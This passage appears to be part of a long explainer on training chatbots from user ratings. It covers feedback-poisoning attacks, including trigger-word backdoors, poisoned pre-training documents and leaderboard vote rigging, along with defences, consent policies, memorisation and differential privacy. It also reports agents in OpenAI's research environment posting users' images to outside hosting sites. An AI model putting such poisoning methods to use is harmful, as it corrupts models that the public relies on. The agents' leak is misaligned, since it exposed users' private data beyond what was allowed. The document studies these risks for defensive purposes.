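| Attacker's aim | Attacker's option chosen before training | Chosen after training | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No clear effect |
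| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The forced-choice results overstate the strength of the attack on knowledge. When the models answered freely, they went back to what they had known before, even with up to 2,000 hostile examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. The code result is more worrying. Hilel and colleagues think it was easier to achieve because the model already knew both the secure and the insecure way to write the code, so training only had to make the insecure way more likely. However, the first version of their paper attributed the 53% to a training set with 2,000 hostile examples rather than 200, so it is unclear how many the attack needs.

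Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not reveal the attack. The researchers reported 11% for the forced choice and 5% for open-ended answers when they replaced KTO with Direct Preference Optimization. They call this result comparable to KTO's, but it looks much weaker.

The researchers tested no commercial product, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Their "ordinary feedback" came from a public dataset that one of their models had already trained on. They chose it because it would barely change that model, whereas real ratings would change a model in many different ways. They also say that a single user could carry out the attack, but their results support this only for a product that lets one person supply hundreds of the ratings in a fairly small training set.

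### Does the number of hostile ratings matter, or their share?

A large product is fairly safe if an attacker needs 10% of all ratings. ChatGPT reportedly collected millions of choices a day, so an attacker there would need hundreds of thousands of votes a day. But size offers no protection if a few hundred votes are enough regardless of how many honest votes there are.

Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters most. With 1,000 hostile examples and 2,000 ordinary ones, their model chose the false financial news 85% of the time, compared with 27% without the hostile examples. With the same 1,000 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 32%. Five times as much ordinary feedback therefore reduced the attack's effect only from 58 percentage points to 41.

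Hostile votes seem to push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them. Suppose a company collects a million ratings, of which 50 concern an obscure medicine. If an attacker adds 200 votes about that medicine, those votes make up 0.02% of all ratings but 80% of those on the subject. An attack should therefore be easiest on subjects that few honest users rate.

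The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pre-training, not from ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the text used to train models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents was enough to make every model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase, but planting 100 was not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

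Souly and colleagues also poisoned the worked examples used to fine-tune a finished model. Again, the number of bad examples mattered most, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But in both pre-training and fine-tuning, the attacker wrote the text the model learned from, which a user who only rates answers can't do. The researchers didn't show that the faults from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and in one test further clean training slowly weakened the attack.

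An older study gives more reason for optimism. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a malicious annotator who mislabels comparisons so that a secret word will switch off the finished model's safety training. Mislabelling 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the secret word, the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher fell from 73% to about 43%. Yet the chat model stayed safe until the annotator had mislabelled about 5% of the data, or 3% when the attack targeted a single topic.

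Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for an attacker. They also assumed, in the attacker's favor, that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the later stage of training. They warned that checking would be harder if developers automatically trained models on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

In their view, the share of bad labels mattered more than the number. Training twice on data with 3% bad labels produced a weaker attack than training once with 5%, although the model saw more bad labels in total. But the second pass repeated the same bad labels, which is different from adding new ones. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on post-training attacks, including this study, had not varied the amount of clean data, so it couldn't separate the effects of number and share. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under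 Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need a large set of false preferences to mislead training on a fixed dataset.

A separate reward model probably makes the attack harder, so methods that learn directly from votes, such as KTO, would be more vulnerable. All of these experiments used datasets of ratings far smaller than ChatGPT's.

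### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly confirmed case of hostile ratings changing a deployed language model. The known attacks used text rather than ratings. In 2016, users deliberately tried to teach bad behaviour to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. More recently, groups have posted false stories online for AI systems to pick up. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

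The voting site Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, would be an obvious target. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the site's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence of safety. A successful attacker has little reason to announce the attack, and the company's benchmark scores may not change. Outsiders can't check for themselves, because companies seldom describe how they vet feedback. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (2023) made this complaint about OpenAI.

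Many users misbehave. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in 2022 and later trained a new version on the conversations and ratings. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimate that about 30% of participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. But much of their feedback seemed genuine. In these hostile conversations, paid raters approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked and 77% of those that users hadn't rated. Most people who are rude to a chatbot are probably not trying to sabotage its training.

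### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is to require a login, screen out bots and limit how many ratings from each account go into training. The leaderboard study estimated that roughly a thousand hostile votes could shift a model's rank on Chatbot Arena without such protections, and the researchers worked with the site to strengthen them. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible. If an attack needs 250 ratings and the company uses at most five from each account, the attacker needs 50 accounts. The company also loses anonymous ratings and most of those from honest users who rate often.

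A company can also filter out ratings that don't fit the usual pattern. When *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested such a filter, some attacks still moved a model up by more than six places. The company can also use training methods that tolerate false labels. According to the paper on label-flip attacks, most existing methods for fixed datasets deal with random mistakes, so it proposes methods that tolerate a limited number of deliberately false labels.

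Judging raters by their whole record can work better than judging each rating alone. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta on a classifier that learned from users to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. To filter the users' labels, they trained a model on some of them and checked how well its predictions matched the rest. One filter dropped individual labels that didn't match, another dropped users with too many mismatches, and a third did both. In the tests with trolls, half of the users were trolls. The table shows the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering.

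| | No trolls | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who mark subtly unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls, but about 46% of the labels it removed were correct. Filtering also made the classifier slightly worse when everyone was honest.

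No method helped against the trolls in the last column. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because nobody had labelled similar messages correctly, so the filters had nothing to compare the false labels with. The obscure medicine presents the same problem, because when nearly all the ratings come from the attacker, a filter that learns from them will treat the attacker's opinion as normal.

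Developers can compare users' feedback with independent labels from trusted raters. For BlenderBot 3, a reward model trained on users' thumbs was right 80.7% of the time, and dropping users who often disagreed with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on paid raters' labels instead gave 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. Adding the users' ratings to those labels raised accuracy only slightly, to 89.2%, although the test favoured the paid raters' labels because paid raters also supplied its answers. Relying on trusted raters also brings back the cost that user feedback was supposed to save.

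A user who disagrees with a trusted rater isn't necessarily hostile, either. Paid raters approved of 53% of the answers that users had marked as nonsensical. Some of those users were probably careless, but others may have understood their own question better than the rater did.

Waiting before using ratings gives a company time to run these checks. Xu and colleagues used ratings collected over more than three months, and had paid raters examine a sample before training the new model. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves far less time. But ratings go stale during the wait, which matters most for fast loops like Cursor's. Waiting also doesn't help against a patient attacker unless somebody examines the ratings.

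### Honest people who look like trolls

Filters that flag raters for disagreeing with the majority can also remove people with unusual knowledge or values. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users belong to a community that knows a certain phrase as an insult, and they give a thumbs-down to answers containing it. Other users give the same answers a thumbs-up, so a model trained on everyone's ratings predicts a thumbs-up. If such answers make up a third of what the community's members rate, a filter that drops anyone who disagrees with the model more than 30% of the time will remove those members. The chatbot then keeps using the insult, and the company also loses the members' ratings on every other subject.

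A company that filters out highly inconsistent users is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, what its model will treat as harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, which reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many inconsistent answers don't express real preferences, so some of those reversals may be improvements.

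A developer could instead look for signs of coordination, such as many new accounts voting the same way on the same day. That would avoid excluding people who merely hold unusual opinions, but many honest users also sometimes complain at the same time. If thousands of people had signed up to give GPT-4o a thumbs-down for flattery in April 2025, their votes would have looked much like an organised attack.

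## Have users agreed to have their conversations used?

Some defences against hostile ratings require a company to keep a record of who rated what, or to pay people to read conversations. Users might accept both if asked. In practice, most have accepted a long set of terms, and a default setting lets the company train on what they write.

### What companies do by default

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI train on conversations from personal accounts by default, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Users can turn this off for future chats in the settings at every company except Meta. Meta's American users can refuse only by not using its assistant, though people in the UK and the EU can object through a form. Meta has also used chats with the assistant to target advertising since December 2025.

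In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the policies of the same companies, except xAI, plus Amazon, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They followed the links from each company's main privacy policy and opened an account with each chatbot to see what new users were shown, which gave them 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot, because its written policies didn't mention AI training. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The study doesn't show how much chat data the companies actually train on, because policies only set out what a company reserves the right to do.

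The companies keep chats for very different lengths of time. The entries for Meta and for OpenAI's ordinary chats come from King and colleagues, and the others come from the companies' current pages.

| | If the user allows training | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | No fixed limit for ordinary chats; up to 30 days for temporary ones |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 years | 30 days |
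| Google | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read the chat | 72 hours |
| Meta | As long as Meta considers necessary | No refusal possible in the US |

A court can override these periods. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that a legal order required it to keep consumer chats indefinitely, and that this obligation ended on September 26, 2025.

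Business customers get the opposite default, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their conversations unless they agree. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy and the public has to ask for it. But the difference is between organisations and individuals, since subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max pay and still have to opt out. Organisations are presumably in a better position to insist on terms.

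Anthropic was the last of the six companies in the study to adopt the consumer default. Previously, it had trained on Claude chats only when users opted in. In August, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that new users would choose whether to allow training during sign-up, and existing users in a pop-up window. Those who hadn't decided by October 8 would have to do so before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic asked users to choose but anyone who wanted to refuse had to change the default.

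### A rating can override the opt-out

OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on an entire conversation if the user rates one answer in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's terms contain the same exception, according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's email address or other ID before using it.

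Google's exception is wider. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from someone who has turned training off includes the last 24 hours of their chats, with any uploaded files and connected-app data in them. Someone who complains about a recipe could therefore also send Google that morning's conversation about a medical test. Staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

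The exception can also apply to business accounts. Anthropic may train on a business customer's conversation after someone rates it, so an employee who rates a conversation can release material that the employer thought was excluded. On OpenAI's developer platform, by contrast, the organisation has to turn on feedback sharing.

There is a practical reason for the exception, since a thumbs-down is useless to a developer who can't see the answer, and someone who complains presumably wants the fault fixed. OpenAI's feedback form carries a note that the company may use the current chat for training. But a user who has opted out has to notice the note and realise that it overrides their earlier choice. A company could collect only the rated answer and the question before it, then ask whether the user wants to include the rest. It would lose some context, which matters when the rating is about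 the whole conversation.

Like ratings, conversations flagged for safety review are an exception, and Anthropic can use them to train the models that detect misuse. OpenAI may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even when the user's training setting is off.

### The people who read the conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, drawing partly on leaked documents and some of the prompts. According to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*, a contractor summarises what the user wanted and scores four possible answers from 1 to 7. Reviewers' instructions are to penalise flattery, unnecessary emojis and claims to human experience, such as "As a chef, I like to".

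The reviewers don't see usernames, and an automated filter is meant to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. Reviewers also see a "user memories summary" drawn from the person's earlier chats, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Even with the name removed, a person may still be identifiable if the summary mentions their town and profession and the conversation describes a rare illness. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it secret.

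OpenAI did not directly answer when 404 Media asked whether it had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts. After the article was published, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". A year earlier, King and colleagues had found that OpenAI's policies mentioned human review and included advice not to enter information that users wouldn't want others to see. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but not where most users would come across it. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations, which is easy to believe, though it is only one person's impression.

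Other companies also have people review conversations. Google warns users about human reviewers in its privacy notice, and Anthropic confirmed that people review Claude conversations when the training setting is on. Meta contractors told reporters in 2025 that they routinely saw information that could identify users. In response, Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see and has rules for handling it, but that some personalisation projects allow access to personal information.

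Project Lily complicates the case for using trained reviewers instead of users' ratings. The reviewers' work partly corrects flattery, which users' own ratings can encourage. But to judge answers to real questions, reviewers have to read what strangers asked, whereas a thumbs-up can go into training without anyone reading the conversation. The reviewers' judgments, though more reliable, may therefore intrude more on users' privacy.

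### Does any of this amount to consent?

People who consent to a use of their data should know what will happen to it, be able to refuse without a penalty, agree to a particular use, and be able to change their minds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. An opt-out default doesn't meet that standard, which is one reason companies in Europe usually rely on a different legal basis for training.

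The companies publish most of the relevant information, but they scatter it across main policies, sub-policies and help pages. King and colleagues found it hard to piece together even though they were looking for it. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which describes the benefit but doesn't mention that people may read the conversations. King and colleagues call this kind of appeal guilt-shaming. That seems a little harsh, since training does produce better models for everyone, but a neutral label would mention the human readers too. Nor would anyone guess from the label that a company can treat a rephrased question or an abandoned chat as a judgement on the answer.

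Whether users have a real choice depends on what they lose by refusing. ChatGPT users lose very little, because they can turn training off and keep their chat history, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains. Google ties chat history to training. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* points out that a user who turns the setting off loses each conversation after 72 hours. Google also disables some connected apps, including Workspace, its email and document service. These restrictions are a product decision that penalises refusal, since ChatGPT shows that training doesn't require them.

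Consent to specific uses is rarer still. A single switch usually covers training on the text, reading by contractors and learning from the user's reactions. Someone might gladly let a company study why an answer was wrong but object to its using the same conversation to make a companion chatbot more engaging. Some companies do offer finer controls. Google keeps recordings of users' voices out of training unless users opt in, and Microsoft turns voice training off by default. But the more controls there are, the easier it is to miss one. For example, turning off the main setting in ChatGPT doesn't change the separate one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Specific consent works best when the company asks users as a new use begins, rather than adding another switch to a menu.

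Users can change their minds about future chats much more easily than about past ones. Opting out doesn't remove anything that a company has already used. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that deleting a chat may not remove it either, since a copy without the identifying details may already be in a dataset. At Google, a chat that a reviewer has read stays for up to three years even if the user deletes it, because Google has disconnected it from the account to protect the user's identity and no longer knows whose it is. Removing what a trained model has learned from a chat is even harder.

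### People who never had the choice

A person who asks for help with a quarrel gives the company information about someone else, such as a friend or former partner. That person hasn't opened an account or seen its settings, and usually doesn't know the conversation exists. Google tells users to get permission before recording others in a live chat and not to enter confidential information, but few people would ask a former partner's permission before describing an argument. Filters help with names and phone numbers, but they are much less useful when the story itself identifies the person, at least to anyone who knows them.

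The Decoder reported that a taskforce of European regulators held OpenAI responsible for complying with the GDPR even when users put personal information in their prompts. If that information is about someone else, that person also has legal rights, including a right to object, but these are of little practical use to someone who doesn't know their information was shared.

Companies differ in how they treat teenagers' chats. According to King and colleagues, Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, although the study found that it didn't check ages when people opened an account. King and colleagues inferred that OpenAI, Meta and Amazon probably trained on teenagers' chats, because their policies allowed teenagers to have accounts and described no separate treatment, but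 this is weaker evidence than an explicit statement. OpenAI now lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's account, which helps only if they have linked the accounts and looked at the setting. King and colleagues recommend that companies never include children by default. The case for this is strong, because teenagers are even less likely than adults to understand what the setting does.

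Adults in distress raise a different problem, because they may have made the choice long before it mattered. Someone who accepts the default setting while asking for help with a spreadsheet is still covered by it a year later, when they write about wanting to die. Smith (2025) reports in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* that Sam Altman warned a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over a user's most sensitive conversations, which he called "very screwed up".

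Asking users for consent again in the middle of a crisis would be cruel, and the answer wouldn't mean much. But if a company leaves all such conversations out of training, its model may handle the next one badly. The company could instead exclude them from ordinary training and use them only for safety work, with stricter limits on who reads them. To do that, it would have to scan private conversations for signs of distress. A thumbs-up is a particularly poor guide to what helped in these conversations, so excluding the ratings loses less than excluding the text.

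### Does an A/B test need consent?

Agreeing to share a conversation is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. The training settings control what a company may do with users' conversations, but not which version of the model a user receives, so someone who has opted out of training can still be in an A/B test of a warmer or more flattering personality.

Companies often change their products without asking users. If a company may give everyone either version A or version B, it seems odd that it would need permission to give each version to half of them and compare the results. Testing can also protect people. If OpenAI had released every GPT-4o update straight to all its users, more of them would have received any bad version. A test limited to volunteers might also miss effects on people who don't volunteer.

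This argument works well for the colour of a button or the length of an answer, but less well for personality, because the company may not be entitled to give everyone version B. If its staff already suspect that a version encourages dependence or feeds delusions, splitting users at random doesn't make it acceptable to expose half of them. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and a company that runs a similar loop on a companion product needs to address the same concern, whatever it calls the test.

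In a well-known precedent, Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds in 2012 to see whether their own posts would change. The results, published in 2014, caused an outcry, largely because nobody had asked the users for permission. They had agreed to general terms of service but did not expect an experiment on their moods.

Asking users to consent to every test would be unworkable, and telling people that they had the flattering version would change how they rated it. A more reasonable rule is to tell users in general terms that they may receive test versions, let them decline, and ask specifically before a test that could affect their mental health or close relationships. The company should exclude minors and people who show signs of crisis from such tests. Because consent doesn't make a dangerous version safe, the company should also decide in advance what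 harm would stop the test. It would need to measure more than thumbs-up ratings and return visits to notice that harm.

### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. For training on chats, companies usually claim a legitimate interest, which doesn't require users to agree. In its notice, Google relies on legitimate interest to improve its models with users' chats, but on consent to do the same with their voice recordings. Wheeler notes that Anthropic describes its interest as ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society. An aim that broad could justify almost any use of data, so any limits have to come mostly from the other parts of the legal test.

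To pass the test, the company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. It also asked whether the company could reach the same goal with less personal data, and whether people could reasonably expect the use. Publishing the required information isn't enough on its own to create that expectation. Users may not have expected practices like those in Project Lily, for example, even though OpenAI had disclosed them.

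A company that relies on legitimate interest must respect users' right to object. Users generally have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A simple opt-out goes further because it requires no reason. The Board's opinion lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before the processing starts, among the measures that can tip the balance in the company's favour. The opt-out might therefore help make training without consent lawful, but exceptions that users don't notice weaken it.

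The GDPR generally prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, political opinions or sexuality on the basis of legitimate interest alone. They need a further justification, such as explicit consent. People discuss all of these subjects with chatbots, often in the same conversation as something trivial. No filter reliably removes this data, so using it is probably the weakest part of the companies' legal position.

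Regulators have done little to test that position. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision is not settled precedent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would settle some of the legal doubt in companies' favour by confirming that they can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, subject to the balancing test. It would also strengthen users' right to object by making it unconditional, and loosen the rules for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it.

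The United States has no comparable federal law. King and colleagues used California's privacy act as their standard because it is the most comprehensive state privacy law. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data and to limit some uses of sensitive information, but it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

### The case for opt-out defaults

Companies argue that training on real conversations makes models more accurate and safer for everyone. Anthropic adds that the data help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats. Users who opt out get these benefits too, so each person has little reason to volunteer, even if everyone would be better off if all contributed. Including people by default solves this problem while still letting those who strongly object opt out.

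An opt-in sample may also be unrepresentative, because differences between groups matter more when few people participate. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are over 65. If 1% of them opt in, compared with 5% of everyone else, they make up only 2.2% of the people whose conversations the company can use. If the company uses an opt-out rule instead, and 20% of them opt out, compared with 10% of everyone else, they still make up 9.0%. In a policy quoted by King and colleagues, Microsoft makes the related argument that more diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures.

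Developers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they need enough volunteers from each group and must collect more personal data to know who belongs to which. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Opt-out samples aren't representative either, because people who discuss sensitive matters have more reason to opt out. An opt-out default also improves the sample of ratings much less than the sample of conversations, because users still choose whether to rate.

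The argument from bias is a reason to get many people to take part, but a default is only one way to do that. A company could ask every user a plain question with neither answer selected in advance, and let them use the product whichever they chose. Anthropic's pop-up came close to this. More people would probably agree than under an opt-in setting hidden in a menu, and their answer would be stronger evidence of consent than a failure to object. If so many refused that the data became useless, that would be evidence that the old default had depended on people not noticing it.

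## Can a trained model expose users' data, and can the data be withdrawn?

Someone who lets a company train on their chats, by choice or by default, has to trust it to keep those chats private. The chats can leak from the company's stored logs, through the people and software that handle the logs, or from the trained model if it has memorised them. A safeguard against one of these leaks may not prevent the others.

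### The logs and whoever handles them

The most ordinary risk is that stored chat logs leak. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database of users' chat histories belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. Such a leak can happen without any training, but training gives companies a reason to keep chats longer, as Anthropic does when users allow it.

Contractors and outside suppliers add to the risk. OpenAI has told customers about a breach at Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics for OpenAI's developer platform. The breach did not reach OpenAI's own systems, but it may also have affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had only written to the help centre.

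In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The company reported "53 instances to date" of agents posting user-provided images to image-hosting sites, in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). It called this "not an appropriate use of this data". The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the exact address to see an image.

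OpenAI was holding the leaked images for training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* reports that the agents had access because the company trains partly on anonymised user data. According to OpenAI, the images came from accounts whose owners had allowed training on their data, though Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, describes them as users who had not opted out. The agents apparently took the images from stored training data, as Oreskovic (2026) explains in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, so the leak did not require a model to have memorised them.

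OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people. The leaks came before OpenAI tightened security in its research environment in August, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). By late September, hosting providers had removed most, but not all, of the images.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that, before training, OpenAI separates images from accounts and runs the images through a version of its Privacy Filter, which removes names, contact details and account numbers. This made the leaked images harder to trace to their owners, but it also means OpenAI can't tell the owners about the leak. OpenAI says its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from matching the images to accounts again.

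### Why removing names isn't enough

Filters miss some identifying details, and the risk of a miss grows with the number of details in a conversation. Suppose a filter catches 98% of identifying details and misses the rest at random. If a conversation contains ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

Personal data is even harder to remove from images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines a huge dataset of images and captions from the web. The dataset's creators had used a tool to blur faces, but the paper estimates that the tool missed 102 million real faces and that at least 142,000 images showed people's CVs. Web images differ from chat uploads, but a photo of a letter or a family is just as hard to clean automatically when a user uploads it to a chat.

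A filter that removed every name from a chat would still leave details that can identify the user. Suppose a user lives in a town of 10,000 people, where one adult in 100 is a teacher and one in 500 has a certain illness. On average, fewer than one person there is a teacher with that illness, so a chat that mentions the town, the job and the illness probably identifies the user.

In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Rui Xin, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much someone who already knew a few facts about a person could learn from a cleaned text. A commercial tool from Microsoft left 74% of the information unprotected in a set of patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Language models also make it easy to infer personal details from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues gave models people's Reddit posts and asked them to infer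 details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time.

A filter could also remove occupations, places and illnesses, but a company training a model to give better medical or legal advice needs many of those details to judge whether an answer was good.

### What a model memorises

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage because it was trained on it. Predictable text, such as the alphabet, doesn't count, because any model could complete it without having seen that particular passage. The usual test gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the rest.

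Nicholas Carlini, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues ran this test on pre-training text in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). A 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Memorisation rose with model size, the number of times a passage appeared in the data and the length of the prompt.

Another test plants a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini, Chang Liu and colleagues, ranks the canary $s$ against every other secret of the same form by how likely the model finds each one, and defines its exposure as

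$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets. For a nine-digit number, $|R|$ is a billion. If the model ranks the planted number first, the exposure is about 30, and if it ranks the number in the middle, as it would on average without having seen it, the exposure is 1. This test can detect partial memorisation that the model would not reveal word for word.

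The pre-training figures don't apply to user feedback. Post-training uses much less text, and some methods never train the model to reproduce what a user or an earlier model wrote. If the feedback trains a separate reward model, the assistant learns only from that model's scores, whereas KTO trains the assistant directly on the logged answers. An approved email to a landlord, for example, may contain the landlord's name and the tenant's address.

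In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Aneesh Pappu, Billy Porter and colleagues (2024) found that models were much less likely to memorise data used for reward modelling and reinforcement learning than data used for direct fine-tuning. Learning directly from preferences, without a reward model, led to more memorisation than the standard method, which uses one. Most examples that a model had memorised in fine-tuning stayed memorised after reinforcement learning. The study covered only code completion, and the preference-learning method it tested was related to KTO but was not KTO itself.

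However, a separate reward model does not fully protect users' data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Federico Barbero, Xiangming Gu and colleagues recovered large amounts of post-training data from published models, including data from reinforcement learning. They compared the models' answers with the training data by meaning, and estimated that matching exact wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found. Much of this data consisted of maths problems and instructions, which developers often reuse. A private chat that appears once in training is probably much harder to recover, but a test that looks only for exact copies can't show that the chat is safe.

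### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one contribution, whatever method an attacker uses. Suppose a company could train twice, once on a dataset $D$ and once on $D'$, which is the same except that it lacks one contribution. Training includes some randomness, so each dataset could lead to many different models. The procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

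$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one contribution can change the probability of any result, so smaller values mean more privacy. The other parameter, $\delta$, is a tiny allowance for cases outside that limit.

To see what $\varepsilon$ means, imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular chat was in the training data and then studies the finished model. Leaving $\delta$ aside, this is how sure they could become:

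| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in any probability | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee itself promises very little.

A guarantee also means little until the company says what counts as one contribution. If it is one message, the guarantee covers each message but not a user's whole history. Someone with 50 messages in the data, each protected at $\varepsilon = 1$, has a combined guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$, which is too weak to be useful. A person who writes about the same illness every week needs user-level protection, where $D'$ lacks everything the user contributed. Even this doesn't fully protect someone whom several users discuss, such as a teacher whose pupils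 all complain about the same incident.

The standard way to achieve differential privacy comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), by Martín Abadi, Andy Chu and colleagues. Ordinary training works out how each example would change the model's parameters and averages those changes. The private version first shrinks any change $g_i$ longer than a limit $C$, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise:

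$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

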